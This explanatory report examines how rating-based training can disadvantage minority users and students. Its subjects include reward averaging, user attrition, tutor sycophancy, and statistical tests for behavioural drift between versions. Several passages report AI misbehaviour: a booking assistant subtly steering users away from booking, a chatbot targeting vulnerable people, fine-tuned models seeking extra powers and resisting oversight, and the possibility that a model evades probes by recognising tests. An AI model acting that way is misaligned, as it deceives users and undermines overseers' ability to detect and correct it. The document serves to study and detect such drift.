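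Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each reply, with a wider range where raters disagree for reasons the text doesn't reveal. They tested this on Anthropic's public preference data, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they combined the two without labels. For a second version of the method, the corresponding figures were 63%, 53% and 41%. The figures depend heavily on the version, but both versions detected that the combined data contained a hidden disagreement. A developer who finds such a disagreement still has to decide what to do about it. The researchers note that giving more weight to strong feelings would help the poor students but could be dangerous, because it would favour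 whoever holds the most extreme preferences.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly a smaller group loses its influence. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes, then trained one reward model on data that mixed the groups in different proportions. The table shows how often the reward model correctly predicted which of two replies each group preferred.

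| Ratio of larger to smaller group | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the loss had occurred by the time one group was twice as large as the other. At 10:1, the reward model predicted the smaller group's choices less accurately than chance, so a chatbot trained on it would tend to move towards replies that this group dislikes. The groups were simulated and deliberately given different tastes, and real groups overlap more.

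### Dialects and countries

Reward models treat dialects differently, but not in a consistent direction. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reported biases against African American Language. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared how ten reward models scored texts with the same meaning in standard American English and African American English. Eight of the ten showed a significant difference on average, but every model favoured standard English on some kinds of task and the dialect on others. Words found only in the dialect scored higher than words found only in standard English, which rules out the explanation that the models simply penalise unfamiliar words. Further training can reverse the bias without removing it. In one family of reward models, the average gap between standard English and the dialect changed from +0.41 to −0.19 after instruction tuning.

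Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, found that such training created disparities between English dialects and in how models reflected opinions from different countries, though it also improved the models' abilities in several languages. A model can also serve people worse because of information it is given about them. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes an earlier study that put short user biographies in front of factual questions. When the biography described a vulnerable user, such as one with little education or poor English, all three models tested were less accurate and more likely to withhold information or talk down to the user.

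None of these studies followed a product through repeated updates on its own users' ratings, so they cannot show how much such ratings contribute to the inequality. Their results suggest that some groups already get worse service before this training begins.

### When dissatisfied users leave

People who get worse service may leave, and then they supply no data at all. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled what happens next. In each round, a developer trains a system to minimise the average loss, a measure of how badly it serves its current users. A fraction of each group stays, and the fraction is smaller when the group's loss is higher. A fixed number of newcomers then joins each group, and the developer retrains on whoever is present. As a formula,

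users next round = users now × (fraction who stay) + newcomers.

Even a system that starts out fair can become unfair. In one of their examples, half the users want a setting of −1 and half want +1, which could stand for short and long answers. A user's loss is the squared distance between the setting and what that user wants, and a fraction e^(−loss) of users stays each round. The system minimises the average loss by choosing the average of what current users want. With equal groups, the setting is 0, everyone has a loss of 1, and 37% of each group stays. If 100 newcomers join each group every round, both groups settle at 158 users.

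Now suppose that chance gives one group 166 users and the other 150. The average moves slightly towards the larger group, so more of its members stay and more of the other group's members leave. The next average moves further in the same direction. While the groups are nearly equal in size, the larger group's lead grows by a factor of 3/e, about 1.10, each round.

| | Start | Round 10 | Round 20 | Round 30 |
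|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller group's share of users | 47.5% | 43.4% | 33.6% | 19.0% |
| Smaller group's members who stay | 33% | 28% | 17% | 7% |
| Larger group's members who stay | 41% | 47% | 64% | 86% |
| Total users | 316 | 324 | 366 | 571 |

A company that tracked only its total number of users would think the product was improving. The average loss across its users would also be falling, because fewer users with high losses would remain.

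Fair starting points can be stable. The lead grows here because a small change in loss has a large effect on who stays. Suppose instead that, at the midpoint, half of users stay, and an extra unit of loss lowers this share by only ten percentage points. The lead then shrinks by 30% a round, and the system returns to equality. The model's predictions therefore depend on how strongly bad service drives people away, which a company would have to measure for each group.

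Data from Meta's chatbot provide some support for the assumption that dissatisfied users leave. Han and colleagues found that a ten-point rise in a new user's share of thumbs-down was associated with 7% lower odds of staying active. This correlation is weak compared with the retention rule in the example. Some badly served users may also stay because they have no better option. If they stop rating replies, training on ratings loses their preferences just as if they had left.

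Hashimoto and colleagues propose changing what the developer minimises. Their method, distributionally robust optimisation, looks for the reweighting of the data, within a set limit, that gives the system the highest average loss, and trains the system to do well under it. In practice, training ignores losses below a threshold and squares the excess above it, so the worst-served users count most. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, only roughly how small a group the method should protect.

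Protecting a small group can make a system much worse for everyone else. In one example, 90% of users want a setting of −1, 10% want +1, and each user's loss is the distance between the actual setting and the one they want. Ordinary training produces a setting of about −1, which gives the majority a loss of roughly 0 and the minority a loss of about 2. Robust training produces a setting close to 0, which gives both groups a loss of about 1. This halves the minority's loss but raises the average loss from about 0.2 to about 1.

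The researchers tested the method on an autocomplete system that suggests the next word of a tweet. They trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets, using different mixtures of African American English and standard American English, and gave 1,000 paid participants ten tweets each to retype with the system's help. Participants then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the two groups of users would grow or shrink. For the African American English tweets, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share of users who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85, with a slight decline for the other tweets.

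The participants gave real answers, but their departures were simulated because a live experiment would have cost too much. The researchers also assigned the dialect at random, so a participant retyping African American English did not necessarily speak it. People who speak it might mind bad suggestions more. The researchers warn against using the method for decisions such as loans or college admissions, since the users with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

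### Preference collapse

A system can lose a minority's preferences even if no users leave and the reward model represents everyone's preferences perfectly. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces this to the KL penalty. Without the penalty, a reward that reflects a 51% to 49% preference makes the model give the majority's answer every time. The penalty prevents this, but it also pulls the model back towards the reference model, which has its own biases.

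Suppose 40% of people prefer answer A and 60% prefer answer B, but the reference model gives A only 1% of the time. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of A by 40/60, so the probability of A falls from 1% to about 0.7%. If 60% had preferred A, its probability would have risen to only 1.5%. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the model almost never gives the minority's answer.

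Their solution replaces the penalty for leaving the reference model with a bonus for varied answers. If the reward model is perfect, the best policy then gives each answer as often as people prefer it, so A comes up 40% of the time. The bonus would encourage nonsense if it applied to every possible string of words, so they restrict it to text to which the reference model gives a reasonably high probability. They used KL divergence to measure how far the trained model's preferences were from the reward model's. With β = 1, their method reduced the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. With β = 0.1, it reduced the Llama model's divergence from 1.53 to 1.33, but the average length of the model's replies rose from 131 to 256, and its text became less predictable, which the researchers consider a drawback.

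These figures may exaggerate how badly ordinary training treats minority opinions. The researchers compared the probabilities of two exact texts, and a longer text is nearly always much less probable than a shorter one, whatever opinion it expresses. The same opinion can also be worded in thousands of ways, and the researchers did not add up the probabilities of all of them. They also did not measure whether any group of people got better answers.

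A model that gives answers in proportion to users' preferences can also satisfy fewer users than one that always follows the majority. If 80% of users want one answer and 20% want another, and the model can't tell them apart, always giving the majority's answer satisfies 80% of users. Giving each answer in proportion satisfies 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The minority then gets the answer it wants a fifth of the time instead of never, but the majority gets its answer only 80% of the time. That may be worthwhile for political opinions, where users benefit from meeting more than one view, but it makes little sense for the length of an answer.

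### Separate rewards for separate groups

Chakraborty and colleagues try to avoid the averaging altogether. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, first sorts users into groups according to their ratings. It assigns each user to whichever of several reward models best predicts that user's choices, retrains each reward model on its assigned users, and repeats. In their experiments with two simulated groups, it sorted every user correctly after four iterations. The method then trains the chatbot to raise the reward of whichever group is currently worst off.

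In one of three tests, the resulting chatbot's replies beat the original model's 60% of the time by the smaller group's standards, compared with 45% for a chatbot trained on a single reward from data with a 10:1 ratio. By the larger group's standards, the rates were 57.5% and 55.1% respectively, so that group was no worse off. The other two tests gave similar results.

This comparison probably overstates the method's benefit, since the MaxMin version seems to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group. The single-reward chatbot trained on equal numbers scored 52% with the smaller group, so separating the rewards may account for only about half of the improvement. Each test used only 50 prompts, so each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. GPT-4 also both played the users and judged the replies.

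MaxMin-RLHF needs several reward models, a guess at the number of groups, and enough ratings from each person to assign that person to a group. Hearts are so rare on Meta's chatbot that few users would supply enough of them. *MPO* (2025) also reports practical limitations in MaxMin-RLHF and proposes a way to combine different preferences after the main training that needs less computation. Concentrating on the worst-off group is also risky, because that group may be tiny or may want something harmful. Coordinated raters can steer a system that learns from ratings, and Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether any method can protect unknown minorities without also giving such raters more weight.

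A company could instead let the chatbot answer each group according to that group's own reward, so that neither has to accept a compromise. In the college example, the chatbot could mention the Pell Grant only to students who need it. It would have to know or infer who is poor, and the same ability to tell users apart allowed Williams and colleagues' chatbot to single out vulnerable people. The chatbot could avoid guessing by asking students whether they want to hear about financial aid, but if its training penalized clarifying questions, it would learn not to ask them.

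## What happens when a tutor is tuned to please its students?

Much of a tutor's work is asking questions when the student would rather be told the answer. A good question can leave a student stuck for several minutes, which feels like failure, while a direct answer feels like help. The benefit of tutoring is what the student can later do alone, which only shows in a test without the tutor, often long after the student has rated the session. The gap between approval and benefit is therefore likely to be wide in tutoring. It is also easier to measure than in most other uses of chatbots, because schools already test what students know, and researchers were comparing ratings with results long before chatbots could teach.

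### Learning more and feeling it less

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching introductory physics to 149 students at Harvard. In the passive version, an instructor gave a fluent lecture and solved the example problems while students filled in a handout. In the active version, students first tried the same problems in small groups, and the instructor then gave the same solutions. The researchers randomly split the students into two groups, which swapped methods between a class on statics and a class on fluids. After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a 12-question test. The team member who wrote the tests had not seen the course materials.

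Students in the active classes scored 0.46 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) higher on the test than students in the lectures, but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, a random student from the active class would outscore one from the lecture about 63% of the time, but the lecture student would report more learning about 65% of the time. A reward model trained on these self-reports would therefore favour lectures.

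In interviews, 15 of 17 students called the active classes disjointed, and 16 found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. Deslauriers and colleagues think that students mistook the smoothness of the lecture for learning and their struggle in the active classes for a lack of learning. Students who knew more physics beforehand judged their learning somewhat more accurately, so the ratings of the weakest students may be the worst guide to what helps them. In another course, an instructor explained the findings in a 20-minute talk near the start of the semester, and by the end over 65% of students said they had come to think better of active learning.

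The tests came straight after class, so they do not show what students remembered later. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) could follow students for longer because the US Air Force Academy assigns them to professors at random, gives everyone in a course the same exams and requires the follow-on courses. Using records of 10,534 students, they estimated how much each calculus professor raised results in introductory calculus and in the follow-on courses.

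Professors whose students did well in the introductory course tended to get better ratings (a rank correlation of 0.36), while those whose students did well in later courses tended to get worse ones (−0.31). The professor who ranked last on later results ranked sixth on ratings. However, the differences between professors were small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised results by only about 5% of a standard deviation, both in the introductory course and in later ones.

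It is less clear whether the professors who raised immediate results also harmed later ones. Professors' ranks on the two measures had a correlation of −0.68, but the model's variances and covariance imply only about −0.15, and the covariance was not statistically significant. All the professors saw the exam in advance, and Carrell and West suggest that some taught more narrowly to it. If so, rewarding an AI tutor for marks in the current course could also be a mistake, though a smaller one than rewarding it for ratings.

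### Two GPT-4 tutors in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment run in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in grades nine to eleven. The researchers randomly assigned whole classrooms to practise maths with GPT Base, GPT Tutor, or only their notes and textbook. Both tutors used GPT-4. GPT Base worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor had instructions, based on teachers' advice, to give hints and hold back the answer. Students had four 90-minute sessions on different topics, each ending with an exam they took without help.

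KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, then scored 17% lower on the exam. Students with GPT Tutor solved 127% more practice problems than those without AI and scored about the same on the exam. Yet students said in surveys that they did not think ChatGPT had made them learn less, according to The Hechinger Report.

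Practice scores correctly ranked GPT Tutor above GPT Base, but they also ranked both above working alone, which the exam results did not support. A company that used practice scores to compare only its own versions would have picked the better tutor without learning that it did not improve exam results. Practice scores would have revealed a drift from GPT Tutor's behaviour to GPT Base's, because the tutor would have lost much of its advantage in practice. They would probably not reveal a drift in which the tutor stayed as accurate as GPT Tutor but gave away more answers.

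*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) finds a similar pattern on a commercial maths platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that students could easily hand to an AI with problems that were harder to hand over, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent and the knowledge they gained. The study did not assign anyone to use AI, so its conclusion depends on those comparisons being fair. It also describes three 2026 experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which AI help improved people's performance in maths and reading but left them less persistent and less successful once the help was removed.

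### When AI tutoring helps

Other recent trials found that students learned more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, this group scored 0.28 SD higher than the others. A week later it scored 0.21 SD higher, although a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if AI had no effect. This group also broke the rules of the first test more often, which the researchers estimate could account for about a fifth of the immediate gain. They saw no rule-breaking in the second session.

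The students who used AI also enjoyed the task slightly more, by 0.58 points on a ten-point scale, so satisfaction and learning can rise together. But they did not rate their own knowledge higher than the other group did, so a company relying on self-assessments would have missed the gain in learning.

According to the chat logs, most AI users asked mainly for explanations, but 9% had ChatGPT do the work. That group's essays scored 1.50 SD higher than those of students without AI, but 0.14 SD lower a week later, when they had to write unaided. The comparison is weak because the group probably had fewer than ten members, and they had chosen to work this way. Better evidence comes from six other experiments that Contractor and Reyes reviewed, in which researchers steered randomly chosen learners towards using AI to help with their own thinking. In four of them, later test scores rose by 0.13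 to 0.78 SD. Of the other two, one tested a structured tutor that did no better than plain ChatGPT. In the other, students got written advice that stopped some of them pasting in questions but did not raise their exam scores.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial of an AI tutor that Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi ran that year with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. A pupil who got the first question of a unit wrong received a prewritten hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM, a model that Google had trained for teaching. A human tutor checked each of LearnLM's messages and could rewrite it before the pupil saw it.

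| Success rate | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with human supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any question after the help, same topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Students tutored by a human were 26 percentage points more likely than those given a hint to answer correctly on the second attempt, but only 4.5 points more likely to do so on the next topic. Rewarding a tutor for correct second attempts would therefore exaggerate the value of a session nearly sixfold. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next topic is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4 points. A person approved every LearnLM message, so the trial does not show how well it would teach alone.

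*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) tested Medly, an AI tutor for GCSE science, the exams that pupils in England usually take at 16. Pupils with Medly averaged 13.95 marks on the final test, against 11.39 for pupils who revised as usual, a difference of 0.33 SD. Only 644 of the 929 pupils who took the first test also took the final one, and more of the control group dropped out (33.2% against 27.7%). This could make Medly's benefit look larger or smaller than it is, depending on whether the control group lost mainly strong or weak pupils.

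An AI tutor can be both popular and effective. *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning* describes a trial in an undergraduate physics course. Students with an AI tutor learned more in less time than students in an active class, and they reported more engagement and motivation. Across the 14 other studies that Contractor and Reyes combined, AI raised learning by 0.19 SD on average (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29).

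These results show that students do not always dislike what teaches them. They are less informative about drift, because they compare a tutor with some other way of studying, whereas training on ratings compares different replies from the same tutor. A tutor that students already like could still get better ratings by giving away more answers. None of these trials retrained a tutor on its students' ratings, so the claim that doing so would damage learning is inferred from the classroom studies and from the effects of such training on other chatbots.

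### What to reward

Studies of how to train tutors use several rewards other than ratings. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues have the tutor talk with a simulated student, played by another language model. After the conversation, the simulated student answers the problem several times, and the share of correct answers is the solve rate. Other language models judge the teaching, including whether the tutor simply solved the problem itself. The reward combines the two:

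reward = solve rate + λ × teaching score,

apart from a constant that does not affect which reply is best. The developer chooses the weight λ. If λ is zero, the researchers expect a tutor that gives many answers away. If it is very large, they expect good teaching but fewer solved problems.

Suppose a simulated student who is given the answer solves the problem 95% of the time, and the judges score the teaching 0.1. A student who is given hints solves it 60% of the time, and the teaching scores 0.9. Hints earn a higher reward only if λ is above about 0.44. At λ = 0.6, they earn 0.13 more. Now suppose the company adds student ratings to the reward with a weight of 0.5, and students rate direct answers 0.3 higher than hints. This adds 0.15 to the reward for giving the answer relative to hints, so giving the answer earns 0.02 more. The student ratings outweigh the rest of the reward, much as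 the thumbs reward outweighed the primary one in the GPT-4o example.

*PEARL* (2026) divides the teaching score further. Its reward model scores the tutor on eight qualities, including accuracy, not leaking the answer, managing how much the student has to think about at once, and emotional support. The scoring accounts for the student's current understanding, so the same hint can score well for one student and badly for another. A penalty on the number of turns discourages long conversations. The developer still has to decide how much each quality counts. Too much weight on emotional support could reward a tutor for reassuring students who need correcting, and too heavy a penalty on turns could reward it for getting to the answer quickly.

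Another approach is to reward predicted learning. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025), by Scarlatos and colleagues, applied DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies, to Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. After the trained tutor's messages, the student's predicted chance of replying correctly was 65%, significantly higher than for any other method tested, including GPT-4o and the original human tutors. Its teaching scores nearly matched GPT-4o's. But the 65% is another language model's prediction and covers only the student's next reply. A tutor could raise it by asking easier questions, without teaching more.

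Teachers' corrections are another possible signal. The tutors who supervised LearnLM changed about a quarter of its messages, and 44.3% of those edits (about one message in nine overall) eased the pace to avoid exasperating the pupil. One tutor described LearnLM asking pupils to explain an answer they had already got right, when they wanted to move on. Training on these edits would make the AI tutor less demanding. Some of that would probably be an improvement, since a pupil who gives up on a session learns nothing more from it, but the trial did not compare edited messages with unedited ones, so we cannot tell from it which edits helped.

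### When the student is wrong

Sharma and colleagues found that raters tend to prefer replies that match the user's beliefs. Student ratings may therefore reward a tutor for accepting a wrong answer, or for softening a correction so much that the student misses it.

When supervisors in the LearnLM trial reviewed their edits, they found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. This is encouraging, but LearnLM had an unusual amount of help. Its prompt included the pupil's incorrect answer and explained the misconception behind it, so the model did not have to work out that the pupil was wrong. A count of factual errors could also miss a reply that says nothing false but praises the pupil's reasoning and doesn't correct the mistake.

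A company could measure this kind of sycophancy directly by giving the tutor each problem twice, once alone and once with a student's wrong answer. Suppose the tutor solves 95% of the problems alone but corrects only 80% of the wrong answers. Ignorance of the subject can explain at most five of the 20 missed corrections in every 100, so at least 15 come from how the tutor responds to the student. If the gap between the two rates grows from one version to the next while the tutor still solves 95% of the problems alone, the tutor is becoming more sycophantic.

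### Slower learners

Adaptive tutors can fail slower learners even when they don't use student ratings. Many older tutors use knowledge tracing, which estimates from a student's answers the probability that the student has mastered a skill. The tutor ends practice on that skill once the estimate passes a threshold, usually 95%. The most common version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, uses four probabilities: that the student knew the skill at the start, learns it at each practice question, guesses correctly without knowing it, and answers incorrectly despite knowing it.

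Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, simulated students who all began without the skill and had a 20% chance each of guessing and slipping. Slow learners had a 5% chance of learning the skill at each question, and fast learners had a 30% chance. A single model fitted to an equal mixture of both groups gave an estimate of 9.6%, which was too high for the slow learners and too low for the fast ones.

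If a student answers the first four questions correctly, the mixed model estimates a 97% chance that the student knows the skill, so it ends the practice. With the true probabilities, the chance is 99% for a fast learner but only 84% for a slow one, because the slow learner's correct answers are more likely to have been lucky guesses.

| Rule for ending practice | Slow learners who had not learned the skill | Fast learners who had not learned the skill | Average unneeded questions (slow / fast) |
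|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 / 5.1 |
| Separate, correct model for each group | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 / 3.3 |
| Three correct answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 / 4.4 |
| Five correct answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 / 9.8 |

Separate models nearly close the gap here because they correctly describe how the students learn. In a second simulation, students improved a little with every question, but the tracing model still assumed that they learned a skill all at once. When it ended the practice, slow learners were answering 49% of questions correctly and fast learners 60%. Fitting a separate model to each group did not correct this assumption, and it lowered the figures to 45% and 56%, leaving the gap unchanged.

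Even the flawed adaptive tutor was much fairer than giving everyone the same amount of practice. With a fixed number of questions, getting the gap as small would have taken an average of about 46 unnecessary questions per student, compared with about five with the adaptive tutor. These results come from simulations, so they show how the unfairness arises but not how large it is in real classrooms.

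Studies disagree about who gains from language models. In the undergraduate experiment, AI mainly raised mid-range scores and hardly changed the highest and lowest. Contractor and Reyes also cite two studies of adults that found opposite patterns. Cruces and colleagues found that people with less education kept some of their gains on a later task without AI, while Autor and colleagues found that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

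### Measuring drift in a tutor

The quickest check is to send every version of the tutor the same set of student messages, including blunt requests for the solution, and count how often it gives the answer before the student has made an attempt. A rising rate is an early sign that the tutor is becoming more like GPT Base. A low rate does not prove that students are learning, since GPT Tutor withheld answers and its students still did no better in the exam than those who had worked alone. A company should also record how many students give up partway, because a tutor can keep its rate low by refusing to help.

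Only a delayed test taken without the tutor measures the learning itself. The test should use new questions, so that neither the tutor nor the students can prepare for particular ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD between two versions of the tutor at the 5% significance level, a company must test about 390 students on each. A single update will probably change learning by much less. If each update lowers results by 0.02 SD, detecting the effect of one takes about 39,000 students per version. After ten such updates the total loss is 0.2 SD, and 390 students per version are again enough, provided that some randomly chosen students have stayed on the original.

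Average results can also hide a loss among weaker students. Suppose an update lowers results by 0.2 SD for the bottom fifth and does nothing to the rest. The average falls by only 0.04 SD, which takes about 9,800 students per version to detect. Detecting the loss within the bottom fifth takes about 390 students from that group per version, or roughly 2,000 students per version in all, if scores are as spread out in that group as in the whole. The company has to form the groups from scores recorded before students first used the tutor, because later scores already include the tutor's effect. It also has to keep testing students who have stopped using the tutor, because otherwise a version that drives away its weakest students will seem to have raised their results.

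## How can a change in behaviour be detected from a system's outputs?

A developer can detect a change in behaviour by sending every version of a system the same prompts, such as student messages for a tutor. The developer chooses the behaviours to watch, such as flattery or giving away answers, and writes a fixed collection of prompts, called a probe set, to test for them. The developer then measures how much a single version's answers vary, compares versions with each other, and looks for the topics and groups of users where the difference is largest. Outsiders who can send the system prompts can do most of this too, because it uses only the system's outputs.

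### Choosing behaviours and prompts

The tests that OpenAI used for release decisions missed the flattery in the April 2025 version of GPT-4o because none of them measured it. An overall score for good behaviour can also miss a change in one kind of behaviour. In a preliminary experiment, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on subtly harmful medical advice. The share of acceptable answers across seven kinds of behaviour fell by 2.6 percentage points, which was within the noise. But the share fell by about 18 points on questions about self-interest, which test whether a model declines resources and powers that its task doesn't require.

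For each behaviour, the developer needs a rule for classifying replies. Kaplan's rule for self-interest records whether the model seeks the extra resource, declines it or hedges, and only declining counts as acceptable. Another language model usually applies the rule, because people are too slow to classify thousands of replies. This classifier can make mistakes without distorting the comparison, provided that it makes the same mistakes on both versions. But if a model learns a subtler form of bad behaviour, the classifier may miss more of it than before. This happened with the filter when Williams and colleagues' booking assistant stopped lying and began steering users away from booking.

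*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of prompts and a fresh set. The fixed set makes versions comparable. The fresh set covers requests that users have only recently begun making, and it can expose a model that does well only on the fixed prompts, perhaps because they leaked into its training data. Some prompts should also include the background notes that a real conversation might contain, since standard tests without such cues missed the manipulation of a small group of users.

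Prompts written to test a model often look like test prompts. Two AI judges rated how likely Kaplan's prompts were to come from a test, giving an average of 6 out of 7. The most test-like prompts showed no less drift than the others, which is reassuring about his experiments. However, if a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, any probe set could miss its drift.

### Measuring ordinary variation

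In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent each prompt 20 or 30 times to two small models and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. She varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, the model should always choose the most probable word.

| Distinct answers as a share of runs | GPT-4o mini | Llama, 8 billion weights |
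|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, temperature 0 | 24% | 9% |
| Slightly reworded prompt, temperature 0 | 57% | 27% |
| Same prompt, temperature 0.7 | 99% | 99% |

A rate of 24% means about seven different answers in 30 runs, although the setting should have produced only one. The effect of rewording is a reason to keep each prompt identical across versions, and to ask each question in several ways so that the result doesn't depend on a single wording.

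Nicholson's figures are only a rough guide, because they count any difference in wording, even if the meaning is the same, and because the paper describes its Llama model inconsistently. A developer has to measure on its own system how much the outcomes it cares about vary.

Kaplan ran a null test, in which every model answered the whole probe set twice, so the true difference was zero. The probe set had 30 questions on self-interest, each in six wordings. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Results for the same model on different servers also varied by up to about 3 points, so a developer should run both versions on the same server.

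Most of this noise came from the models' own randomness. The classifier gave the same label to 98.5% of 600 replies when it scored them a second time, and it accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better classifier would.

### Calibrating with known drift

A test that shows no change in an unchanged model might still miss real drift. In October 2026 Kaplan checked his probe set against drift of known strength, using the versions of Qwen3.5-9B that he had trained on different shares of harmful medical advice. With the model's reasoning switched off, and compared with a version trained only on correct advice, acceptable answers on self-interest fell by 5 points when a quarter of the advice was harmful, 15 at half, 30 at three quarters and 43 when all of it was.

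He also calculated the smallest change that each comparison would detect 80% of the time, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Self-interest | Accepting human oversight | Refusing harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% harmful advice against none | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% harmful advice against none | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, correct advice against no fine-tuning | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

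When a quarter of the training data was harmful, the score fell by 5 points, which was less than the 8-point change the test could reliably detect. To reliably detect a change half that size, a developer needs four times as many questions.

These limits also determine what a result of no change means. With reasoning on, Kaplan could say that the version trained on 75% harmful advice was within 3 points of the one trained on correct advice, but that limit does not hold with reasoning off.

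The calibration covers two small models that Kaplan changed deliberately by supervised fine-tuning. Nobody has yet calibrated such a test on drift caused by user ratings. That drift may be slower or affect different behaviours.

### Counting changed outcomes

The simplest comparison is version disagreement, the share of prompts whose outcome changes between two versions. Abbas and colleagues write it as

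D = Pr[ g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x) ],

where g_t(x) is the outcome of prompt x with version t, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. Suppose that out of 1,000 prompts, 40 change from correcting the user to agreeing, and 10 change in the opposite direction. Version disagreement is 5%, while the rate of agreement has risen by 3 percentage points. The statistic doesn't show which direction is more common, but it does give the developer 50 pairs of answers to read.

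Version disagreement misses any change that leaves the outcome the same. If the outcomes are "gives a hint" and "gives the answer", a tutor whose hints have become wrong will show no disagreement. Abbas and colleagues therefore advise scoring correctness separately.

Comparing two versions' answers prompt by prompt counts random variation as change. If a version has a 5% chance of flattering the user on any prompt, two runs of that version will differ in whether they flatter on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of prompts. A new version with an 8% chance will differ from the old one on 12.2%. A developer who doesn't know the 9.5% figure might take the whole 12.2% for drift.

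Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou made an early comparison of this kind in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). According to Kaplan's summary, they found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also measured how often one version's outputs disagreed with each other, and reported rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

The main objection to the study was that it measured changed behaviour, not lost ability. For example, if a model starts putting formatting marks around its code, a test that runs the whole reply as a program will fail even though the code is correct. This is a good objection to the claim that the models had become less capable, but not to the finding that they had changed. A customer whose software depended on the old format would still have had a problem. Those models are long out of date, and the study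 now matters mostly as a precedent for measuring a version against itself.

### Comparing whole distributions

A developer can also compare two sets of answers without deciding in advance which outcomes matter. A two-sample test estimates how surprising the difference between the sets would be if both came from the same distribution. To compare texts, it needs a kernel, which is a rule for scoring how similar two answers are. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) combines three averages of that score:

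MMD = (similarity of two old answers) + (similarity of two new answers) − 2 × (similarity of an old answer and a new one).

If the versions are identical, an old and a new answer are on average as similar as two old ones, and the result is zero. (Some papers use the name for the square root of this quantity.)

*AgentProv* (2026), which audits AI providers by the tools their models choose, uses a kernel that scores a pair of choices 1 if they are the same and were made in response to the same kind of prompt, and 0 otherwise. The formula then reduces to the squared distance between the shares of each choice. Suppose a tutor used to reply with hints 60% of the time, questions 30% and full answers 10%, and the new version uses them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Two old replies match with probability 0.46, two new ones with probability 0.38, and an old and a new one with probability 0.41. The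 discrepancy is 0.46 + 0.38 − 2 × 0.41 = 0.02, which equals the squared distance between the shares, 0.1² + 0² + 0.1².

Free text needs a finer kernel, or measure of similarity between answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses one that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. To judge whether the resulting discrepancy between two versions is larger than chance would produce, a developer can pool their answers, shuffle the version labels many times and recalculate the discrepancy each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a discrepancy as large as the real one, the test reports a difference at the 5% level.

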